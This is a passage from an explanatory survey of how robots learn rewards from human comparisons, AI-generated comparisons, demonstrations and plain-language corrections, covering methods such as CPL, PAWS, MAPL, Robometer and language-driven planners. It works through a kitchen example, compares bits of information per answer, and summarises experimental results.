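Each sum runs over the actions in one clip, and this version leaves out discounting. Suppose each clip has two actions, and the policy gives those in the first clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and those in the second 0.5 and 0.1. With α = 1, the formula gives an 83% probability that the person will choose the first clip. If they do, training makes the first clip's actions more likely relative to the second's.

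The policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot all drift upwards as Q values can. But many policies fit a limited set of answers, including some that favour actions absent from every recording. Hejna and colleagues give rejected clips slightly less weight in the formula, which favours policies that stay close to the recordings.

CPL was compared with P-IQL, which first learns a score for each step and then trains a policy on the recordings. The test used six simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with one comparison for every two clips. CPL did better on five of the six tasks when both methods received exact positions, and the two performed about equally well on most tasks when they received camera images. With images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for P-IQL.

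In those tests, a program answered according to regret, as CPL assumes people do. Results with human answers were mixed. CPL scored 109 against P-IQL's 89 on one hopping dataset, but 48 against 72 on one walking dataset. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 answers, so the researchers first trained a model to predict the human answers and used it to label many more pairs.

CPL doesn't learn a separate reward function, which becomes a problem if the user buys a different robot arm. An engineer could use a reward function for the spoon task to train a policy for the new arm, but the old arm's policy may be useless on it. CPL also requires the designer to know how steeply the person discounts later events, which is hard to find out.

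### Scoring whole segments

Some goals depend on what has already happened. A robot doing a double backflip looks much the same in its first rotation as in its second, so a reward based only on the current state and action cannot reflect how many flips it has completed. *Preference Transformer* (2023) uses a reward model that also takes earlier steps into account. With 300 human answers, a simulated one-legged robot learned the double backflip, while one trained with an ordinary reward did not.

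Even when each step can have its own score, comparisons may not reveal what that score should be. Suppose the user rejects a 3-second clip because the gripper is above the pan in the middle second. The true rewards for the three seconds are −1, −6 and −1. Scores of −6, −1 and −1 have the same total of −8 but assign the largest penalty to a harmless movement in the first second. Other comparisons that show these moments in different combinations could reveal which scores are right, but a few hundred answers may not include enough of them.

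Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, keep the total and avoid using the individual scores. Their method has three steps:

1. A neural network learns a score for each step, so that the totals predict people's choices between clips.
2. The algorithm gives each recorded clip a weight of exp(total score / λ).
3. The policy learns to imitate all the clips, with more influence from those that have higher weights.

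λ controls how selective the imitation is. Suppose four clips have totals of 2, 1, 0 and −1. With λ = 1, their weights are 7.4, 2.7, 1.0 and 0.4, and the policy learns mostly from the first. With λ = 10, all four count almost equally. Taranovic and colleagues choose λ through the *effective sample size*, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this example, it is about 2.09 clips for λ = 1 and 3.95 for λ = 10. Deciding that about 10% of the clips should matter is easier for a designer than picking λ directly.

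They compared several methods on ten Meta-World tasks, repeating each test with ten random seeds. A trained agent answered the questions.

| Method | How it trains the policy | Success with 50 answers | Success with 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Imitates recorded actions | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Inverse preference learning | Through Q | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| CPL | Directly from the answers | 42.9% | 67.6% |
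| P-IQL | On learned step scores | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | On scores that depend on earlier steps | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS, with a simple network | On clips weighted by their total scores | 50.8% | 78.3% |

With 50 answers, the leading methods performed similarly, and two methods did worse than plain imitation. With 500 answers, PAWS had a clear lead. To find out why, Taranovic and colleagues kept its scoring network but weighted each action by its own score. Success fell from 78% to 67%, which supports their claim that the individual scores are unreliable.

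In another experiment, ten people made 50 comparisons on each of two tasks. PAWS opened a door in 86% of attempts, against 77% for the best alternative. On a button-pressing task, its lead of one or two points was too small to show that it was better.

PAWS gives every action in a clip the same weight. This suited the recordings, which came from four policies of different skill, so a clip that began well usually stayed good. But an excellent run that passes over the pan for one second would get less weight throughout, even for the parts worth copying. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect weighting each step separately to work better when good and bad actions are mixed at random.

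### Starting from a rough reward

In all these methods, the robot has to use comparisons to learn even what an engineer could easily write down. For the spoon task, a simple reward could penalise the distance between the gripper and the spoon. This reward ignores the pan, but it gets the arm moving in the right direction.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep such a *prior reward* r₀ fixed and use comparisons to learn a correction r′:

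r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

The sum goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, so the correction only has to account for the answers that the prior predicts wrongly. In the kitchen, the correction could learn to subtract points near the pan. The researchers limit the correction to between −1 and 1 per step and rescale the prior to a similar size.

Three kinds of prior each led to faster learning than PEBBLE across eight simulated tasks: a simple formula, reward code that GPT-5 wrote from a description of the task, and a reward learned from demonstrations. The GPT-5 prior worked best for the arm tasks with exact positions, but for walking it led to slower learning than the simple formula. A written description can thus save a person from answering many comparisons, so language can supplement comparisons as well as serve as an alternative to them.

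The prior was most useful when answers were scarce or wrong. When the researchers cut each round of questions from 50 to 5, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the rates for the simple formula and the GPT-5 prior stayed at 85% or more. In another test, a program gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. A comparison method without a prior then pressed a button successfully in 16% of attempts, compared with 99% with the simple formula. When 15% of answers were wrong, the figures were 2% and 46%.

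Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the simple formula used as the prior, and the agent still learned to press the button every time. The correction network receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn that low values are good.

Five volunteers answered 400 questions on a window-opening task, and the prior again led to faster learning than PEBBLE. But the screen showed each clip's total reward as a guide, so this is a weak test of unaided human judgement.

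The researchers then moved policies from simulation to a physical Franka arm without further training. Markers on the objects let cameras track their positions. For each entry below, they ran 20 trials with each of five separately trained policies.

| Task | Training steps in simulation | PEBBLE | With a simple prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Push a block | 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
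| Push a block | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick up a block and carry it to a target | 600,000 | 0% | 85% |
| Pick up a block and carry it to a target | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

Training in simulation avoids wear on the arm and can run faster than real time, but someone must first build a simulator that behaves enough like the real objects. This is easier for a block on a table than for a soft or slippery object. The comparisons came from a program with access to the true reward, at a rate of 50 every 5,000 steps, or 6,000 answers after 600,000 steps. A person who took 4 seconds over each would need almost 7 hours, so the physical trials show that the policies transfer but not that a household user could train them.

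### Comparisons made by AI models

An AI model can answer the questions in place of a person. RL-VLM-F, a method from 2024, had a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, compare images of a robot's states. The method then used the answers to train a reward function for that task. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that such models are expensive to query and that a single image contains little information about speed.

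Their own method trains a simulated four-legged robot from written records of its movement. GPT-5-mini receives two runs as a series of measurements and decides which is better on each of three qualities:

- **Velocity:** how closely the robot follows the commanded speed and direction.
- **Stability:** whether the body stays level and at the right height.
- **Smoothness:** whether the commands change gently and the robot avoids stumbling.

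Each quality has its own prompt. The researchers ask the model each question several times and take the majority answer, although asking once led to almost the same final policy. A neural network then learns a separate score for each quality, and the algorithm adds the scores using weights the researchers choose.

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the AI's answers on 100 pairs of runs with an expert's reward function. When a single prompt asked for three separate rankings, the AI was right 67% of the time on velocity, 67% on stability and 98% on smoothness. Separate prompts with repeated queries raised accuracy to 88% on velocity and 76% on stability. When the AI was asked for one overall judgement, it agreed with the full expert reward in 63% of cases, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

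The robot's reward at each step is the *change* in its combined score since the previous step. A robot that stays in an equally good state earns no further reward, which removes the incentive that kept the arm hovering beside the stove. Without this reward design, the robots learned more slowly and ended with worse policies on all four terrains.

With 500 pairs of runs for each reward model, policies trained with MAPL followed speed commands about as well as policies trained on the expert reward, and better on some terrains. All three qualities were necessary. Policies trained on velocity alone did not learn to walk, and the best combination of two qualities earned roughly half as much reward as all three.

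MAPL replaces the expert's formulas but still depends on some expert judgement. Chen and colleagues chose the three qualities and gave smoothness more weight on stairs and obstacles than on flat ground. They tested MAPL mainly against LAPP, an earlier method that normally combines AI comparisons with a hand-written reward, but they removed that reward for the test. Their result therefore shows that separate judgements work better when AI comparisons are the only feedback. All the tests were in simulation.

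If an engineer can specify the stages of a task exactly, a simple program can make the comparisons. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use a *finite automaton*, a list of stages with rules for moving from one to the next. For the spoon, the stages might be reaching the hook, gripping the spoon and bringing it to the counter. Each run gets a score:

score = w₁ × (stages completed in order) − w₂ × (distance to the next goal)

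The weight w₁ is much larger than w₂, so completing a stage matters more than getting close to one. The algorithm uses these scores only to decide which run is better, and then learns a reward from those choices. It also adds the current stage to the robot's state, so the reward can depend on what the robot has already done. This method needs no human answers, but it cannot learn a preference that nobody wrote into the stages.

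### Reward models for many tasks

The methods described so far need new comparisons for each task. Some researchers now train one large model to evaluate videos of many robots and tasks. The user supplies an instruction such as "take the spoon from the hook", and the model estimates how well the robot in a video carries it out.

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models without special training often give noisy or inconsistent scores. Small models trained for one task fit the look of that task too closely and do not transfer well. A middle course is to continue training a large model on robot videos. Liang and colleagues describe one such model, RoboReward, which learned to grade progress from 1 to 5. Other AI models produced the grades it learned from by pairing videos with altered instructions, so that a run that succeeds at one task can serve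 as a failure or a partial success at another.

Grades are hard to assign when a robot drops an object, picks it up and drops it again. Robometer therefore combines grades with comparisons. It builds on a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters and learns from more than a million trajectories, which come from 21 kinds of robot as well as from people. Training combines three tasks:

- **Progress:** estimate how far the task has advanced at each frame. In a successful demonstration, the target rises steadily from 0 to 1.
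- **Success:** decide at each frame whether the task is complete.
- **Preference:** decide which of two videos fulfils the instruction better.

Nobody had to compare the videos by hand. Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task, and others contain videos of different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction. In a third group, the program plays part of a successful video backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work. Both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the model cannot judge quality by length.

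Robometer ranked runs more accurately than earlier models, with a rank correlation 14% higher on average. It was also 32% better, in relative terms, at telling successful runs from poor ones. Adding comparisons helped even when all the recordings were expert demonstrations, so part of the gain came from the comparisons. Liang and colleagues then used the model to train policies for physical robots, and these succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as policies trained with the best alternative.

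The way Robometer learns also suggests two ways it could go wrong. Its training treats progress in a demonstration as rising with time, so an operator who pauses halfway still appears to be getting closer to the goal. More importantly for someone teaching a robot at home, the comparisons are about completing an instruction and don't include that person's tastes. If an expert takes the spoon by swinging it across the stove, the recording still counts as a perfect example of "take the spoon from the hook".

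## How much one answer tells the robot, and which question to ask

The robots in the experiments above needed from 50 to several thousand answers. Part of the difference comes from the questions, because answers to some questions narrow down the possible rewards far more than answers to others. The first premise of the argument for language is that a phrase carries more information than a choice. To test it, we need a way to measure how much each one narrows down the possible rewards.

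### Counting bits and counting rewards

Suppose a robot has 16 candidate reward functions for the spoon task. One of them is right, and all are equally likely. Its uncertainty, or *entropy*, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each candidate. Here H is 4 bits, because it takes four halvings to get from 16 candidates to one. The *information gain* of a question is the amount by which the robot expects H to fall once it has the answer.

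Another approach is to count the rewards that are still possible. If the reward has continuous weights, there are infinitely many, so researchers measure the volume they fill instead. When people never make mistakes, the two measures agree, and halving the set is worth one bit. But if people can make mistakes, no answer rules out any candidate, so the set stays at 16 even though some candidates become very unlikely.

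On average, an answer cannot give the robot more information than the robot's uncertainty about what the answer will be. With two possible answers, the limit is one bit, which a question reaches only if both answers are equally likely and the person never makes a mistake. A single surprising answer can give more. An answer that rules out 15 of the 16 candidates gives 4 bits, but the robot will get it only one time in 16, so the question gives 0.34 bits on average.

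The most information an answer can give depends on the number of possible answers. Picking the best of four runs can give up to 2 bits, and adding an "about equal" button to an ordinary comparison raises the limit from 1 bit to 1.58.

Mistakes lower the gain considerably. Suppose a question divides the 16 candidates into two groups of eight, and the person answers correctly 80% of the time. After the answer, the favoured eight share 80% of the probability and the other eight share 20%. The entropy falls from 4 bits to 3.72, a gain of 0.28 bits.

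| How often answers are right | Most bits per answer | Answers needed for 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.53 | about 8 |
| 80% | 0.28 | about 14 |
| 60% | 0.03 | about 138 |

These are best cases. As some candidates become more likely than others, it gets harder to find a question that divides the probability evenly. A robot that receives fallible answers also never becomes completely certain.

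Real rewards also have far more than 16 candidates. Six weights with 100 possible values each make 10¹² combinations, or about 40 bits. Identifying the right combination takes at least 40 answers if every answer is correct, or about 143 if 80% are. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call learning from comparisons very inefficient for this reason, and Bıyık makes the same point.

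### Choosing the question

A robot can learn more from each answer by choosing its questions, which is known as *active querying*. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) adds that this helps avoid hard-to-detect errors in the reward, since people focus on the parts that are still unclear.

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), the robot chose the question that would remove the most volume from the set of possible rewards. It also generated the pairs of trajectories instead of picking them from a list. In a driving simulation, this method found the right reward faster than methods that ignored earlier answers when choosing questions, or that did not generate their own questions.

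Because people make mistakes, *volume removal* does not delete candidates outright. It reduces the weight of each one according to how poorly it predicted the answer. If the robot thinks the person will choose the first run with probability p, the expected removal for a two-way choice is

volume removed = 2p(1 − p)

The volume removal score is highest, at 0.5, when the robot predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either run. This can happen because the robot doesn't know what the person wants, or because the person has no reason to prefer either run. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that showing the same run twice achieves the maximum score, although the answer teaches the robot nothing. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually stops at a different one.

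They propose choosing questions by information gain, which they write as

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, if the reward were known)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew exactly what the person wanted. This remaining uncertainty is high when the two runs are hard to tell apart. Subtracting it favours questions that the person can answer easily but whose answers the robot cannot predict.

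In an example from the same paper, a household robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the user's favourite. Volume removal may lead it to offer 4.9 and 5.1. Suppose the return falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the favourite speed, and β is 1. A user whose favourite is 8 would then choose 5.1 over 4.9 only 55% of the time. Offering 3 and 7 also tests whether the favourite is above or below 5, but the same user would choose 7 98% of the time.

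| Speeds offered | Robot's forecast for the faster run | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.007 bits |
| 3 and 7 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 bits |
| 1 and 3 | 73% | 0.40 | 0.26 bits |

The first three questions score equally well on volume removal, but the information gain from offering 3 and 7 is about a hundred times that from offering 4.9 and 5.1.

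Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly generated users. Information gain led to faster learning on all four, including when users could answer "about equal". They then asked 15 people about two simulated tasks and 12 people about a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the resulting behaviour. The participants had ranked the relevant features beforehand to make their answers more consistent, so ordinary users might find the same questions harder.

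The robot can also use this method to decide when to stop asking questions. The designer gives each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops when no question is expected to provide enough information to justify its penalty. The designer must therefore decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth. The calculation also relies on the model of how people choose, and if that model is wrong, the robot may misjudge which questions are easy.

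### Asking many questions at once

When the robot chooses one question at a time, the person has to wait while it updates its estimate and searches for the next pair. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) instead collects a batch of pairs and uses *experimental design*, a branch of statistics, to select which ones to ask about. Several people can then answer at the same time.

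Their method describes each pair by a vector x, which lists how much the two runs differ on each feature. It adds up the selected pairs in a matrix

V = λI + Σ x xᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The algorithm then picks pairs that make the determinant of V as large as possible. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights around the current estimate.

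Suppose λ is 1 and there are two features, speed and distance from the pan. In two of the available pairs, the runs differ by 2 in speed only, and in another they differ by 1 in distance only. Selecting one of the speed pairs raises the determinant from 1 to 5. Adding the other speed pair would raise it to 9, but adding the distance pair raises it to 10. The algorithm therefore selects the distance pair next, even though the two runs in that pair are more alike.

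Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that must balance a pole, with a program supplying the preferences. Over ten training runs, the version with experimental design performed best and needed far fewer answers than the versions without it. They do not promise such savings on every task, because an earlier proof shows that the hardest cases need many answers whatever the method. Their criterion also does not account for how predictable an answer is, so it can select a pair with an obvious winner.

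### Comparing groups of runs

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues tried to get more information from each choice by having people compare groups of runs. Their software sorts up to 200 runs by similarity and displays them in a circular chart. The user selects two groups, moves or removes any runs that do not fit, and says which group is better. The software turns this choice into as many pairwise preferences as there are runs in the larger group. An earlier system had used every possible pairing between the two groups, but when Kompatscher and colleagues tried this, the robot often got stuck with a mediocre policy.

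Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning trained a simulated hopping robot for 21 minutes with the group tool and 21 minutes with ordinary comparisons. They produced 86.7% more preferences with the group tool, and 10.8% of their preferences with it were wrong, compared with 12.8% for ordinary comparisons.

The 86.7% figure is based on the pairs that the software derived, not the choices that people made. When someone picks one group of eight over another, the software records eight preferences, but the choice has only two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. If the person picks the wrong group, all eight preferences are wrong. Sorting the runs into groups may convey additional information, since the user has to decide which runs belong together.

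A simulation by Kompatscher and colleagues suggests that derived preferences are less useful than ordinary ones. When the researchers gave each method the same number of preferences on six tasks, groups chosen by the algorithm led to clearly worse policies than ordinary pairs. Groups chosen by a simulated user did slightly better than pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant, and this simulated user knew the true return of every run.

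For the ten experts, the average final reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs. Seven of them got a better policy with groups. The difference is encouraging but, with so few people, not statistically significant. The study shows that experts can produce labels faster with the group tool, but it is less clear whether robots learn faster from those labels. Some participants found the group tool more mentally demanding, and everyone had 30 minutes of training before they began.

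### Why demonstrations lead early and comparisons later

Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations were ahead after five queries, but comparisons were ahead when feedback was unlimited. The volume of possible rewards also helps explain this reversal.

Suppose a user loses *a* points for every second the arm takes and *b* points for every second it spends above the pan. Each possible reward can be plotted on a plane, with *a* on the horizontal axis and *b* on the vertical axis. Only its direction from the origin matters, because the scale of a reward does not affect which behaviour is best. At the start, all 360 degrees are possible. A correct answer rules out every direction on one side of a line through the origin.

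The true values are 1 for *a* and 5 for *b*, and getting the spoon is worth 10 points, as before. The arm can take these routes:

| Route | Seconds | Seconds above the pan | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Short detour | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Medium detour | 8.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Long detour | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A user who demonstrates the task will take the short detour. The robot can infer that this is better than every other route, so one demonstration gives it several lines. Because the short detour beats going straight across, *b* must be at least 3 times *a*. Because it beats the longer detours, *a* can't be negative. This leaves an 18-degree wedge of possible values for *a* and *b*, whereas a single comparison gives only one line and leaves 180 degrees.

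But further demonstrations in this kitchen add no information, since the user will always take the short detour, whether *b* is 4, 5 or 50 times *a*. Comparisons between worse routes can narrow the range. If the user prefers going straight across to the long detour, *b* is at most 6 times *a*. If they prefer the medium detour to going straight across, *b* is at least 4.5 times *a*. Together these two answers leave a wedge of only 3 degrees.

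Larian and colleagues prove the general result that, with unlimited, error-free feedback, comparisons leave a smaller volume than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops, as long as some comparison reveals a preference the other feedback does not. In their model, a correction compares only runs with the same starting point, and an emergency stop compares a run only with a shortened version of itself.

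Comparisons may not take long to overtake demonstrations. In their simulated task, one demonstration left a narrow wedge, but random comparisons had nearly caught up after 15 to 20 queries. In the kitchen example, two well-chosen comparisons did better than any number of demonstrations, but the robot might have learned very little from two random ones. Larian and colleagues saw this in a grid world with lava, where two random runs rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Comparisons chosen without a strategy led to worse behaviour there than emergency stops did.

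The geometry assumes that people never make mistakes. If a user clicks on the wrong run once, the robot rules out the true reward and can't recover it. To allow for mistakes, the robot would have to lower the probability of the rewards on one side of the line instead of ruling them out. The tests also used simple grid worlds, where giving a demonstration doesn't require skill with a joystick.

Palan and colleagues use demonstrations to get a rough estimate of the reward, then refine it with comparisons.

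### A theory of learning from language

None of these measures was designed for language. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when feedback in words helps a learner. The learner chooses an action, receives a comment and tries again, without ever seeing a numerical reward. It has a set of hypotheses about the task and drops those that do not fit the comments.

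The *transfer eluder dimension* measures the difficulty of a task. Suppose the learner has tried several actions and kept every hypothesis that fits the feedback. If two of the remaining hypotheses disagree about the reward for another action, the learner is still uncertain about that action. The dimension is the length of the longest possible sequence of actions in which the learner is still uncertain about each action before trying it. A low dimension means feedback on a few actions determines the rewards of all the rest.

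In the main example, the learner must find a hidden solution with L steps and S options at each step. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With 5 steps and 10 options at each, there are 100,000 possible solutions.

| Feedback on each attempt | Dimension grows with | 10 options, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
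| What the first wrong step should have been | L | 5 |
| The full solution | Does not grow | 1 |

The last column leaves out constant factors, so it shows the scale of the problem rather than an exact number of attempts. A learner that knows where its first mistake is can solve one step at a time, and if it also knows the correction, it doesn't have to try the options.

This is a large advantage for language over a yes-or-no reward. The reward is so slow because it only shows whether everything is right, and the result is almost always no, so the first attempt provides about 0.0002 bits. The one-bit limit is not the cause, because identifying one solution among 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, and 17 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough.

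The table has no row for comparisons, which could do far better than the reward here. If a person can say which of two attempts gets further before its first mistake, or that they are tied, the learner could test the 10 options for a step in pairs. It would need at most 5 comparisons per step, or 25 in total. That is close to the number of answers needed when the person points out the first mistake, and several times the number needed when the person corrects it.

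The theory depends on three assumptions:

- **The truth is among the hypotheses.** The learner also has to know what reward each hypothesis assigns to each action.
- **The learner can check a hypothesis against a comment.** Given "too close to the pan", for instance, it must be able to tell which rewards fit.
- **The feedback is unbiased.** Comments may be noisy, but on average no false hypothesis fits them better than the true one.

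The third assumption would fail if a user complained about the arm's speed when the noise was really bothering them. Xu and colleagues prove that language is no harder to learn from than rewards if the comments also distinguish between hypotheses at least as well as rewards do. However, the dimension they use to measure difficulty can overstate it. The dimension can be infinite when a comment reveals the best action but not the rewards of the others, even though the learner needs only one attempt.

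The setting is a *bandit problem*, in which each attempt is a single choice that does not affect the next. The five-step solution counts as one action, so the learner does not have to work out which moment of a run a comment refers to. There is also no robot arm to move and no sequence of changing states. The experiments used a language model playing Battleship and Minesweeper. They compared ways of using the same feedback, and did not test language against comparisons.

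### When a phrase carries more than a choice

Suppose a user can ask for more or less of one of six qualities of a run, such as speed or distance from the pan. There are 12 possible phrases, so a phrase can carry up to log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. Choosing among 12 runs has the same limit, but the user would have to watch all 12.

How much of this information the robot gets depends on why the user picks a particular phrase. In the table, "more" and "less" are equally likely for every quality, unless the robot already knows the answer.

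| How the user picks a phrase | Robot's understanding | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Names the change that matters most to them | Always right | 3.6 bits |
| Names the change that matters most to them | Right 80% of the time, otherwise hears one of the other 11 phrases | 2.2 bits |
| Picks a quality at random, then says "more" or "less" correctly | Always right | 1 bit |
| Picks a quality at random, then says "more" or "less" correctly | Gets the quality right, but the direction only 80% of the time | 0.28 bits |
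| Says something the robot already knew | Always right | 0 bits |

A phrase gives the robot more information than a two-way choice when what the user chooses to mention reveals something about the reward and the robot has a good model of how users choose. If users mention whatever comes to mind, only the direction of the change they ask for is informative, so the phrase gives no more information than a comparison between two runs that differ in one quality.

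"Move farther from the pan" can also give the robot the same information as a single choice. Suppose the arm has just gone straight across and the user means that the short detour is worth the extra 3 seconds. The robot learns that *b* is at least 3 times *a*, just as it would if the user had chosen the short detour over the straight route. In both cases, it still doesn't know how much extra time would be too much.

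So the first premise is true of what a phrase *can* carry, but not of every phrase. A robot that selects its comparisons well can also target exactly what it is uncertain about. With phrases, the user decides what to talk about, and the robot can influence this only by choosing which run to show.

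## Instructions, corrections and descriptions in plain language

A phrase can give a robot more information than a choice between two runs, but only if the robot can turn the words into behaviour. Researchers have found several ways to do this, and each works better for some kinds of sentence than for others.

### Four things a sentence can do

A person who talks to a robot may be doing any of four things:

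- **Commanding an action:** "reach for the spoon from the left"
- **Changing a motion:** "the same again, but higher"
- **Stating which features are good or bad:** "nothing should pass over a hot pan"
- **Praising or blaming:** "well done"

A command replaces whatever the robot was about to do, while a change keeps most of the motion and alters one aspect of it.

Many short phrases could be doing more than one of these things, and the robot has to guess the rest.

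| Phrase | What the user may be doing | What the robot has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| "Slower near the pan" | Changing this run, or stating a rule for every run | How much slower, and how close counts as near |
| "To the left" | Commanding a movement now, or changing the path next time | How far, and whose left |
| "Not like that" | Blaming | Which part was wrong, and what would be better |

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) translates "slightly" into 30–50% of the largest step the robot's controller allows, "more" into 50–80% and "much" into 80–100%. The researchers chose these ranges after a few trials in simulation, and another robot might need different ones.

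"To the left" is ambiguous when a user faces the robot, because the user's left is the robot's right. The camera may add a third viewpoint. When Kwon and colleagues asked two robot models for "the middle bowl", meaning the middle of a row on the table, the models took the bowl in the middle of the camera image. Misreadings of this kind accounted for about half of the instructions the models failed on.

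A vague correction such as "Not like that" gives the robot very little information. Srivastava, Goodman and Sadigh (2023), in *Generating Language Corrections for Teaching Physical Control Tasks*, describe the same problem in teaching people. "That was okay, try again" applies to any task but doesn't help the learner improve, while advice about gripping the handlebars helps only a cyclist. Timing can make up for some of the vagueness. In *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), a person takes control when the robot goes wrong and describes the reason. The timing of the takeover shows which part of the run went wrong, and the description explains what the mistake was.

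### Changing a planner's costs

A motion planner looks for the path with the lowest total penalty. Suppose each second adds 1 point, and a robot arm can reach a spoon in 4 seconds by passing straight over a pan or in 7 seconds by going around it. The planner chooses the straight route. If the user then says "stay away from the pan", and the software adds 5 points for each second above it, the result changes. The straight route spends one second above the pan, so its penalty rises to 9 and the planner chooses the detour.

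Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, trained a neural network to turn corrections in plain language into costs for a robot's planner. The network takes a sentence, an overhead image and the robot's position, and produces a map of costs for positions, another for speeds, and a mask that marks where the costs apply. For "go slower", the mask covers the whole scene, and the planner keeps the new cost as a permanent constraint. For "go to the left of the bottle", the mask covers only a path to that spot, and the planner ignores its original goal until the arm gets there.

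The planner alone failed on 6.4% of the simulated problems, because it improves a path bit by bit and can get stuck. On those problems, one correction raised success from 0% to 81%, and a second raised it to 93%. Over all the problems, success rose from 94% to 98% and then 99%. The arm had the coordinates of its target throughout, so the test shows that corrections in words can help a planner that is stuck, but not that they can teach it a person's preferences.

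When the network had to find the target from words alone, success depended heavily on the phrase. On problems the planner could normally solve, changes of speed always worked and "stay away" worked 95% of the time, but "left of" worked only 45% of the time and "behind" 20%. "Left of" worked on 82% of short paths and 12% of long ones. With a physical arm, the network handled new wordings in 17 of 20 trials but recognised new objects in only 4 of 10.

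The training scenes had contained just four kinds of object. Bahety and colleagues get around this limit with a general vision-language model, which writes the cost as a short program:

cost = gate × (correction cost + λ × task cost)

The gate is 1 where the correction applies and 0 elsewhere, and λ is the weight given to finishing the task. For "slower near the pan", the gate could switch on within 20 centimetres of the pan, and the correction cost could rise with speed. The software uses the moments just before the person took over to work out how large a violation should trigger the correction. The robot's existing policy then proposes several short movements, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost.

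Bahety and colleagues report average progress of 61.0% on physical tasks with five to eight corrections per task, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The corrections also worked with new objects and in new scenes. But the user had to steer the arm as well as describe the problem, so the gain did not come from words alone.

### Steering a policy, then training it

A *language-conditioned policy* chooses a robot's actions based on camera images and a sentence. The user can correct the robot by giving it a different sentence.

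In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) combined two policies on a two-armed robot. Every 4 seconds, a high-level policy selects a sentence such as "pick up the bag", and a low-level policy turns it into joint movements. If the user says "stop" and then "move a bit to the left", the low-level policy receives this correction instead of the selected sentence.

The software saves each correction with the camera images from 2 seconds before the interruption onward. The researchers later train the high-level policy to produce the user's sentence when it receives similar images, and leave the low-level policy unchanged. After this training, the high-level policy issued corrections without help, such as "open the gripper wider" before a second attempt at grasping.

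The robot packed a bag, prepared trail mix and cleaned a plate. Shi and colleagues report that success rose from 15% to 50% with live corrections, and from 15% to 45% after training, when nobody was correcting the robot. Each test had 20 trials, so each trial counted for 5 percentage points. Training improved success by 15 to 45 points, depending on the task and how much of it the robot had to complete.

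The corrections took little effort to give, but the robot needed a lot of preparation before it could follow them. Operators had first steered it through the tasks by remote control while describing each movement aloud. They also recorded extra examples of corrections they had wanted to give to earlier versions. The recordings for bag packing alone contained about 1,200 different phrases. Even so, the robot often failed while a person was correcting it live, and Shi and colleagues attribute these failures to the low-level policy.

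*Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) describes an older system, OLAF, that also trained a policy on spoken corrections. OLAF converted the corrections into new target actions after the run, so the user did not see an immediate change.

### Writing reward code

A language model can also turn a user's words into a reward function written as computer code. Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, had 35 people without technical training teach 78 tasks to five types of robot, mostly in simulation. A session went as follows:

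1. The user types an instruction, such as "lift the apple".
2. PaLM 2, a language model from Google, writes 10 to 15 lines of code. These might reward the robot for bringing its gripper close to the apple and then for raising the apple by 25 centimetres.
3. A planner finds movements that earn a high reward, and the robot carries them out.
4. The user watches and types a correction, and the model writes new code.

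The user could give up to seven rounds of feedback. The median round took 56 seconds, and users spent most of their time watching the robot.

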